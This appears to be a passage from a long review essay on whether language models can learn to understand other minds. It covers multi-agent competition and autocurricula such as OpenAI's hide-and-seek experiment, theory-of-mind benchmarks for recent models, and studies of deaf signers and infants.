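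Drives could still affect competence by shaping what a learner does. Even the modest inheritance Heyes allows, such as an interest in faces and a liking for company, gives a child years of practice with people who respond. A language model benefits from records of practice that other people's drives produced, but it has less to go on where no one left a record, for instance when two groups without a common language have to agree on how to trade. Drives also do not seem to be enough by themselves, since Heyes cites deaf signers in Nicaragua as evidence that understanding minds depends on culture.

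### Evidence that would count against each objection

If Sutton's objection is right, a model with fixed weights will fall behind a person who keeps learning. To test this, researchers could have a model and a human newcomer interact with the same unfamiliar people for several months, and periodically ask both to predict what each person will do. If the model, using only the growing record of its conversations, improved as much as the newcomer, it would not need to change its weights to get to know people.

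A language model would provide strong evidence against the cultural-technology view if it generated a claim about human behaviour that nobody had written down, specified what evidence would refute it, and turned out to be right. The evidence would be stronger from a base model than from one trained with reinforcement learning, because Yiu and colleagues already regard such training as closer to truth-seeking.

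Byrnes's claim about motivation would be doubtful if a base model consistently sought approval or company, whichever character it was writing. His claim about ability would be doubtful if randomly initialized networks, trained only to predict sights and sounds containing no language, developed a grammatical language among themselves. If they did so only after someone rewarded them for coordinating, Byrnes would be right that prediction is not enough, but the reward they needed would not have to be a human social drive.

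## The case that competition is needed to go beyond human level

If human text alone cannot take a language model beyond human social skill, the model needs another source to learn from. Some researchers, many of them at DeepMind, expect that source to be other learners, because whenever one member of a group improves, the others face a new problem.

### Why a lone learner runs out of problems

Leibo and colleagues begin their 2019 manifesto with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on the 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

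When a learner is surrounded by other learners, the best behaviour keeps changing, so the learner meets new situations just by doing what has worked best so far. The manifesto calls this exploration by exploitation. The learner also has to acquire new skills, because deciding to block an opponent is much easier than working out the sequence of movements needed to do it.

When an agent learns alone, researchers have to supply new problems for it. DeepMind built simulated 3D worlds in which agents learned to navigate mazes and pass tests borrowed from psychology, but each new world took about as much labour as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose that life on Earth solved it because each species changes the conditions that others must adapt to. Early photosynthesisers, for example, released the oxygen that many later organisms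 depend on.

Cooperation can generate problems too. When herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, and together they ruin it. The group can punish those who overgraze, but each herder would rather leave the punishing to someone else. If they hire watchmen, someone has to check that the watchmen do their job. The argument therefore requires other learners whose interests partly conflict, a broader category than opponents in a contest.

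Leibo and colleagues themselves ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not." In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so the challenges repeat and no one gets any better. Self-play programs can cycle in the same way if they forget how to beat their earlier versions, which is why successful ones usually practise against a large and varied set of old opponents. Other animals have arms races too, but Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped the cycles because their exceptionally long cultural memory let innovations accumulate.

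That answer gives culture a larger role than the solitaire example suggests. A language model starts with much of that cultural memory but does not compete, unlike a self-play agent, which learns by competing and starts with no such memory.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an autocurriculum produced at OpenAI in a simple game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents are spheres that can move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team is rewarded. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if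 a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the arena. They get no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using a ramp. After 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their shelter.

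The researchers had expected this to be the last stage, but after a total of 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when off the ground, and an agent gripping the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

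Competition also directed the agents' exploration. For comparison, the team trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When these agents received the full set of observations, they moved around less and hardly moved the boxes. The hide-and-seek agents had a reason to move boxes, because a shelter kept them out of sight.

The skills the agents learned in hide-and-seek transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained on the exploration reward. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the exploration agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight.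 On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although they had been building shelters for millions of games. In its public account, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents could not use this skill in another context without a lot of further training.

The experiment confirms that a very simple reward can lead rivals to set each other a series of new problems. But Baker and colleagues thought the game would probably produce no more than its six stages. The agents could only use what the designers had put in the arena, and when the team varied the arena less between games, fewer stages appeared. Competition therefore reduced the problem problem without removing it, because someone still had to build a rich enough world. The agents' discoveries were also mostly about boxes and ramps, and a seeker can learn to climb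 into a shelter without any idea of what the hiders believe.

### Absorbing culture and adding to it

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which started from nothing, a language model learns from the written record. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues restated the case for competition with such models in mind. They accept that today's most successful systems absorb the accumulated output of human culture, but write that "assimilation does not imply creation". As an example, they say that an algorithm trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which was that light passing through two narrow openings behaves like a wave.

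A model can write new training text for itself, but this tends to remove rare cases. If one negotiation in a thousand takes an unusual course, a random sample of a thousand negotiations will miss it about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model that learns only from a sample that misses it will probably not reproduce it for its successor. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that interacting agents could avoid this decline because each keeps changing the situations the others encounter. They hope for "compounding innovation", in which each new behaviour creates the opportunity for the next.

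They concede that multi-agent systems had not achieved this when they wrote. Learning in such systems usually settles into a fixed pattern or a cycle. In two-player zero-sum games, as the players become more skilled, the strategies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the players stop encountering anything new. The authors conclude that compounding innovation is probably possible only outside such games, where agents can form alliances, acquire reputations and learn from one another. But if innovating takes a lot of effort, imitators may do better than innovators, and the population then produces less that is worth copying.

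The proposal is to combine several mechanisms that have each had only partial success: competition for resources, arms races, social relationships, and groups that direct their members' behaviour. The main evidence that the combination works is human culture. But human history contained all these ingredients at once, along with language and a physical world to experiment on, so we can't tell from it which of them a machine needs. The double-slit example also supports gathering new evidence rather than competition, because physicists needed to see what the light did, which involved no opponent.

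### New problems without rivals

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, asked what any system would need in order to keep making discoveries. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. The observer studies the series up to time t and then predicts the item at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

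- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the series helps the observer to predict the rest.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because nothing more surprises the observer once they have learned how the static is distributed. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which improved through self-play, satisfies both for human observers. Professionals would not have expected some of its moves, and people who study its games play better against it, but with more training it finds new ways to beat them.

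Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn from the model. They also doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a static dataset that teaches a model to keep discovering, since people seldom record how an idea developed. But no human can master the whole training set, as the observer in this argument must, and Hughes and colleagues grant that a model may appear open-ended to people across a broad enough domain. A negotiator might therefore keep meeting moves that are new to him from a model that only recombines what others have written. The researchers also note that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when the model combines ideas in its context and something outside it checks the results.

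Hughes and colleagues also consider sources of novelty other than rivals. Programs can generate tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, or produce many variants of an idea and keep the promising ones. In a system called POET, simulated agents learn to cross terrain that grows harder as they improve, and the program sometimes moves an agent to another agent's terrain. Some agents learn to cross terrain that they could not have learned to cross by training on it directly. The changing terrain takes the place of an adapting opponent, but Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can cross every terrain the program can generate.

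In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot surpass them across many important subjects. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from "grounded" rewards, which are measured consequences such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate and need not come from competition. If people instead score an action before seeing its consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate.

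Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with no opponent, by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton also cite the success of self-play in games as evidence for reinforcement learning, but they add that those methods did not carry over from closed games with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

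Other people can still be part of such experience. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because it measures the result of the agent's recipe. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn to bargain from the deals customers accept or refuse. The customers have their own interests and adapt to the agent, but they don't have to be training alongside it.

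AlphaProof still began with human proofs. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to scale up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Success at social tasks would weaken both the case for text and the case for imitation.

### Sutskever's change of view

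Sutskever, who made one of the best-known arguments that models can learn a great deal by predicting text, once expected general intelligence to come from competition. In emails from June 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Elon Musk, he listed self-play as a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities. He wrote that agents find one another challenging however clever they are, as a group of children do, so the solution is to become more intelligent "without bound". A month later he wrote that, given enough computing power, researchers might find the right algorithm within two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation with many agents.

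The July email also warned that people could still exploit OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 by "playing weirdly", even though the program had beaten its best human tester. An agent that has practised only against agents like itself can be very strong against ordinary opponents and still fail against a style of play it has never met.

Sutskever also made a biological argument at a machine-learning conference in 2017 and repeated it the next year. He suggested that human ancestors' brains grew quickly over the last two million years because rank in the tribe had come to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did. In his account, a slightly larger brain was an advantage against rivals with large brains. This is essentially Humphrey's ratchet, and Sutskever admitted that he had little published support for it. He expected a society of competing agents to develop language, theory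 of mind, trade and politics by the same process.

Sutskever gave a more practical reason in a 2018 talk (Hart 2018, *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*). He said self-play converts computing power, which was becoming cheaper, into data, which was scarce. His team had trained simulated robots to push each other out of a ring. When the researchers removed one robot's opponent and applied large random forces to the remaining robot, it kept its balance fairly well because it was used to being pushed. But he said that nobody had yet taken an agent out of self-play and fine-tuned it for a useful task that other methods could not solve. The hide-and-seek team tried something similar a year later, with the mixed results described above.

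By November 2025, Sutskever had a much lower opinion of self-play. He told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that it had interested him because it needed only computing power, which matters if data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he now called it "too narrow", at least in its older form, where agents compete against each other, and said it was good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

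Sutskever thought self-play was still in use in other forms. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge. In prover-verifier training, one model produces solutions and another checks them. A model acting as judge can also earn rewards for finding mistakes. Sutskever also suggested that competition could make agents more varied. In his view, pretrained models resemble one another because they learn from much the same data, but an agent that sees its rivals trying one approach to a problem has a reason to try another.

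His two positions are closer on social skill than on general intelligence. In 2017 he expected language, reasoning and everything else to emerge from competition among agents. Pretraining has since produced much of this without competition. But the skills he still recommends self-play for are largely those that Humphrey thought had driven the growth of human intelligence. The criticism that self-play is "too narrow" is serious if the goal is to build a general mind, but much milder if the goal is to train negotiators.

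### Whether competition is necessary or only useful

The evidence does not support the claim that general intelligence requires competition. Pretraining gives language models a wide range of abilities without competition, and AlphaProof improved far beyond the human proofs it had by working with a checker. Even if the people who wrote the training text owe their intelligence to competition, that is no reason to make machines compete too.

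The claim that competition helps a system go beyond what people have written is much easier to defend. Self-play took programs past the best human players at Go, and agents competing at hide-and-seek found strategies that the game's designers had not foreseen. Competition probably also matters more for social skill than for mathematics, because a proof checker applies the same rules however good the prover becomes, while someone who has lost one negotiation to a trick will look out for it in the next. A learner that practises only against fixed opponents can learn to rely on tricks that stop working once people notice them.

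An adaptive partner is therefore valuable, but that partner could be a person. The main advantage of using copies of the learner is speed. In one standard run, the hide-and-seek agents played about 132 million games in 34 hours, which no group of human volunteers could match. The disadvantage is that the learner learns how its copies behave. If they all share a mistaken idea of how people bargain, more practice with one another may make them better at exploiting each other without correcting the mistake.

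## How well language models reason about other minds

The evidence from theory-of-mind tests changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because researchers began to test how models act as well as how they answer questions. Nearly all the models tested had been through post-training, so the scores are weak evidence of what pretraining alone supplied.

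### False-belief stories

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved about nine in ten false-belief stories. Later that month Tomer Ullman replied with *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so the right answer is that she believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, which changes the right answer to popcorn, but GPT-3.5's answer was still chocolate.

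The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), scored the models much more strictly. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

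*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on tests of false beliefs, hints, irony, misdirection and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. In one faux pas story, a visitor calls some curtains horrible, unaware that her host has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, it answered correctly. It had apparently inferred the answer the first time but avoided committing to it.

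### Stating a belief and using it

A model can thus have information about a character and fail to use it. The position paper *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models* (Riemer and colleagues, 2024) centres on this problem. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to report or predict what others think and do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond to them sensibly. The open models Riemer and colleagues tested could often predict a very simple partner's behaviour and still choose a poor response to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on this "literal–functional gap".

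*SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) used very short stories to measure the gap between inferring what a character knows and using that to predict or judge behaviour. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The model had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. GPT-4o answered over 95% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 49.5% of those about behaviour and 15.3% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. When the researchers reminded it of its answer about what the character knew and told it to think about the character's state of mind, the last two scores rose above 90%.

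All three questions depend on Mary being unable to see into the can, but only the first indicates that her knowledge matters. For the other two, the model has to infer this. The evidence from reminders fits that explanation. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested several remedies on three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Reminders plus a little extra training on similar questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on predicting behaviour by 40.8 percentage points. Reminders produced most of the improvement, and the training added 1.3 to 5.5 points across the three models.

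It is less clear how well the largest current models do on these stories. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) reran nine older benchmarks, asking each model for only the label of its chosen option. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% of the SimpleToM questions right, about the same as guessing between the two options. But GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6-Luna overall on the nine benchmarks, so the set-up probably did not show what the newer model can do. At most, the result suggests that the old weakness can still appear when a model answers immediately.

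Moore and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding use of beliefs in *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* A player had to persuade a target, a simple program, to choose a particular proposal by revealing selected facts. When the player already knew what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people. When the player had to find this out first, people succeeded 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview, and the researchers suggest that people knew to ask about the target's preferences. This is another case of a model failing to ask what is on someone's mind, but o1-preview dates from 2024, and newer models have done much better on a related task.

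### Producing a belief by arranging what people see

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test. The model joins the scene and has to give a character a particular belief without telling her anything. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really at reception. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Moving the laptop before Olivia leaves would fail, because she would see it go.

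The harder goals combine up to three such requirements, and some concern what one character believes about another's belief. The 600 tasks take place in five settings, from a hospital to a wedding reception. Each task also has a version written as a story with questions, so that acting and answering can be compared on the same material. Forty people did 15 tasks each, dragging characters and objects around a picture of the rooms. The table shows the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed, calculated from the published counts.

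| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but passed only a third of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did about equally well at both and often passed the active version of a task after failing the questions. The gap is therefore not inherent to language models. Slater and colleagues do not know why GPT-5 differs, but they suggest that training models to work as agents may have made the active tasks easier for them.

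GPT-5 also beat the human participants by about 25 points. The participants were online workers who had one attempt per task, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not pass two easy examples. People's scores varied somewhat less between settings than GPT-5's did, although the puzzle is the same whether it is set in a hotel or a military base. The tasks are also simpler than ordinary deception. The characters go wherever the player sends them, never wonder why, and believe exactly what they have seen, whereas real people would ask why someone keeps moving the laptop. The test is still a good measure of whether a model can work out who saw what.

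### An opponent that anticipates

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used an opponent that reacts to the player's choices. In their inspection game, an employee decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own past choices would shape the employee's expectations. The employees were 67 people and 399 runs of models from four families.

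On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.545 per round on average and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference too small to be reliable. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, because it shirked in about 95% of rounds however often the employer caught it. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's choice before each move, its payoff rose to 0.556, about the same as people's.

GPT-4.1's predictions of its opponent were better than chance, but the same prompt raised the payoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash by more than half even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. Some of the benefit must have come from breaking the habit of making the same choice every time, which any alert employer can exploit. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4.1 could already read its opponent and only needed prompting to do so.

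Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the choices people and GPT-5 made. In one model, the player learns only from rewards. In another, the player tracks how often the opponent makes each choice, and in a third, the player also considers how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. The third model fitted both people and GPT-5 best. Simulations using this model reproduced how often people changed their choice from one round to the next, but GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% in its simulation. The model therefore only partly describes GPT-5's play, even though GPT-5 played as well as people did.

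GPT-5 also had an advantage over people because it could see the last ten rounds and take its time, while they had to remember the history and choose within four seconds. With the same advantages, it also outscored people in a second game, rock-paper-scissors.

### A partner who knows less

Cooperating with someone can be as demanding as outwitting them. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cooperate using Schelling points, which are choices that people can agree on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in shuffled order, and they win only if they pick the same word.

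In one item, the first player is a bespoke tailor, the second is a general surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". Suppose first that each knows the other's profession. If each picks the word closest to their own trade, the tailor says "fabric", the surgeon says "scalpel", and they lose. They also lose if each picks the word closest to the other's trade. They can avoid both mismatches by choosing "stitches", which relates to both trades.

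Now suppose the tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor except that the tailor knows this. The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so "stitches" no longer stands out as the shared word. Since the surgeon's profession is the only one both players know, the surgeon should pick "scalpel" and trust the partner to see why. The tailor has to set aside both "fabric" and "stitches" and pick "scalpel" too.

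Finally, suppose that neither player knows the other's profession, and both know this. A tailor who picks "fabric" has forgotten that the partner doesn't know they are playing with a tailor. Rocca and colleagues expect both players to choose "bicycle", the word unconnected to either profession.

The words stay the same, but the right answer depends on what each player knows, so a model cannot succeed throughout by word association. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word one time in 16. Fourteen models were tested on ten such items with three styles of prompt, for a total of 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading model in the group, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. The others were open models of 1 to 31 billion parameters and a light version of Gemini. Most of them succeeded only about 20–30% of the time in the second situation,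 often failing because the player who knew more ignored the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

The last result is the least certain, because "bicycle" is not the only sensible answer. "Stitches" goes with two of the other words, so two strangers might well choose it. No one has yet tried the game on pairs of people, so it isn't known how often they would agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the items, which may have helped it find the expected words. The failures in the second situation are harder to attribute to a flaw in the test, because the prompt stated exactly what each player knew.

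### Cooperation over many steps

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two to four agents carry out tasks over time in a simulated home. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things the others do not, and can send few messages. The agents might have to place an object on the right cabinet when only one of them knows which cabinet that is. Before including a task in the benchmark, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when all of them had all the information. Afterwards, they asked each agent what its partners knew.

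On the harder of two sets of tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and o3, were much better at answering questions about their partners' knowledge than at completing the tasks. Averaged over single attempts, they answered 45.0% of the questions correctly and completed about 5% of the tasks. When only success in all three attempts counts, they scored about 16% on the questions and completed none of the tasks.

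Poor performance on the hard set is partly by design. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for that set 90% of the examples were tasks that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed. On the standard set, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Gemini Flash also scored higher on tasks than on questions. Juneja and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, so the scores cannot be compared with human performance.

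The researchers read 40 failed attempts and traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the agent that knew the right cabinet named it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know. Other agents kept asking a partner to do something in a room it could not enter. People make similar mistakes, but these agents had the relevant facts available.

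### Failures in current models

The most recent test uses stories again, but with several layers of belief. Earlier benchmarks measured difficulty by counting the layers in a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", which has two. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this count is misleading. If Amy and Ben watched together as someone last moved the cake, a reader needs only that event to answer, and more witnesses would add layers without making the question harder. The question really has two layers if Amy saw Ben watch the cake go into the fridge and later, after he left, saw it go into a cupboard. Amy's own belief then depends on the second event, while her belief about Ben's belief depends on the first.

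By this standard, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, really had four layers. The check also weakens the evidence in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street and colleagues, 2025), because none of the upper-level statements in its test required as many separate events as the statement had layers.

You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions that require tracking every layer of nested belief. Answering directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% right with one layer and 32.5% with four, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. Four leading models averaged 20.0% with four layers when answering directly and 60.5% when they could reason at length first. In a small trial, people got 6.7% right with four layers, though they could not reread the stories. Deeply nested beliefs are still hard for current models, but these results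 are not evidence that models are worse at them than people.

People find the transparent-bag task trivial, but GPT-3.5 failed it in early 2023. By that summer, GPT-4 was passing most of Kosinski's controlled tasks. GPT-5 later passed four-fifths of Slater's false-belief puzzles, which required it to invent the events itself. A model that knew only the usual shape of such stories could not have done this. Some models can now also act on beliefs as well as state them, at least in short tasks with clear rules.

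Two weaknesses have lasted longer. Models still sometimes overlook what another person knows when nothing in the prompt draws attention to it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when neither player knew the other's profession. As of May 2026, leading models, including GPT-5.4, often failed to pass on a fact while it was still useful when working in teams on household tasks. No one has published results for GPT-5.4's successors on the same tasks.

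## Whether language alone can teach an understanding of minds

A model that can work out who saw what may have learned this from text, later training, or both. Research on deaf people who grew up with plenty of company but almost no language helps narrow down the source, because their situation is roughly the reverse of a language model's.

### Company without language

Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and few of those parents become fluent signers. Many of these children therefore learn their first full language years late, although they have watched other people all their lives. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared these late signers with deaf children who had signed with deaf parents from the start. They tested the children's understanding of minds using pictures of thoughts, which required little language. The late signers still did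 worse, even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and mental control.

Nicaragua offers a sharper comparison because the language was new. The deaf schoolchildren in Byrnes's example created only the first version of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which later groups of pupils developed further. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. In the picture task, as Scientific American describes it, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. The signer then chooses between two pictures of the boy who left, now back and looking either under the bed or in the new place.

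Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as those for "know" and "think", and did not show an understanding of false belief. Over the two years, those whose language developed also showed a better understanding of false belief. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something that social experience does not.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested people with even less language. Homesigners are deaf people who know no conventional language and communicate with their families through gestures of their own. The four tested were aged 26 to 35 and had ordinary social lives. They could identify what someone across the table was seeing as well as anyone else.

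In the false-belief test, each participant first fell for two tricks. The plate with the most cookies turned out to hold fakes, and a matchbox contained a key. The participant then earned money by predicting what a newcomer would choose. Someone who understands false belief should expect the newcomer to fall for the same tricks.

| | Fake cookies: passed | Matchbox: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
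| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners weren't guessing, because they always predicted that the newcomer would act on what they themselves knew, for example by matching the matchbox with a padlock. But four people is a very small sample. Schooling may also matter as well as language, since half or more of the Spanish speakers failed each test despite having heard a full language since birth.

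Other results suggest a smaller effect. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, studied 12 children who had first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late but now signed fluently. They scored 75% on signed stories about people's thoughts and feelings, compared with 83% for native signers. On the false-belief questions alone, the scores were 80% and 82%, too close to count as a difference. A brain region that normally responds most to stories about mental states was less selective in the late signers, as it is in younger children. Learning language late may therefore slow the development of an understanding of minds without preventing it.

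The studies make a good case that language helps people understand false beliefs, and those of homesigners suggest that it may be necessary, but they do not show that it is sufficient. Late signers miss years of conversation as well as vocabulary, and everyone who passed the tests had also lived among people who responded to them. A language model has the words without that experience, so only tests of models can show how much language alone can teach.

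### What infants may understand before they speak

Heyes's critics think that children are born with more of this skill than she allows, and some studies of infants seem to support them. Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds understand false beliefs, based on what seemed to surprise them. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) then recorded where 20 children aged 25 months looked when a woman was about to reach through one of two windows for a ball. Most looked towards the window that matched her false belief about the ball's location.

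Later studies did not reproduce this result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find it in 48 two- to three-year-olds, or in a second test with 78 children of the same age as those in the original study. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, found that only about half of the infants looked at the correct window even when the woman had no false belief. If a child does not anticipate the reach at all, her gaze cannot show whether she understands beliefs, so these failures are stronger evidence against the method than against infants' understanding of beliefs.

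A much larger project, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), studied an easier question, whether people look in different places depending on whether someone knows where an object is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers did not. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues reviewed this and other projects by the same consortium and concluded that larger samples cannot make up for unreliable measures. The claim that infants understand false beliefs is thus much less secure than it looked in 2007, but nobody has refuted it.

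### How much of human performance text accounts for

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, put the question to a model directly. They wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her do it or is out buying snacks. The story breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

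log₂ [p(garage) / p(fridge)]

A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is the right answer only if David was out. The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't succeed with a rule such as always choosing the first place mentioned. For comparison, 613 people each completed one story.

In a second step, the researchers used GPT-3's probabilities to predict the human answers, then checked whether knowing what David had seen improved the prediction. It improved the prediction a good deal, so the model had not extracted everything that guides people. GPT-3 was sensitive to what the character knew, but less so than people were. Since GPT-3 was a closed model, outsiders could not check what it had trained on.

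Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models with public weights, including many base models. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the top performers. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters. No model fully explained the human answers.

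The remainder shows what these models failed to learn from text, but the text may still contain it. The sample did not include the leading closed models, and the upward trend with model size gives no reason to think that 74.5% is a ceiling.

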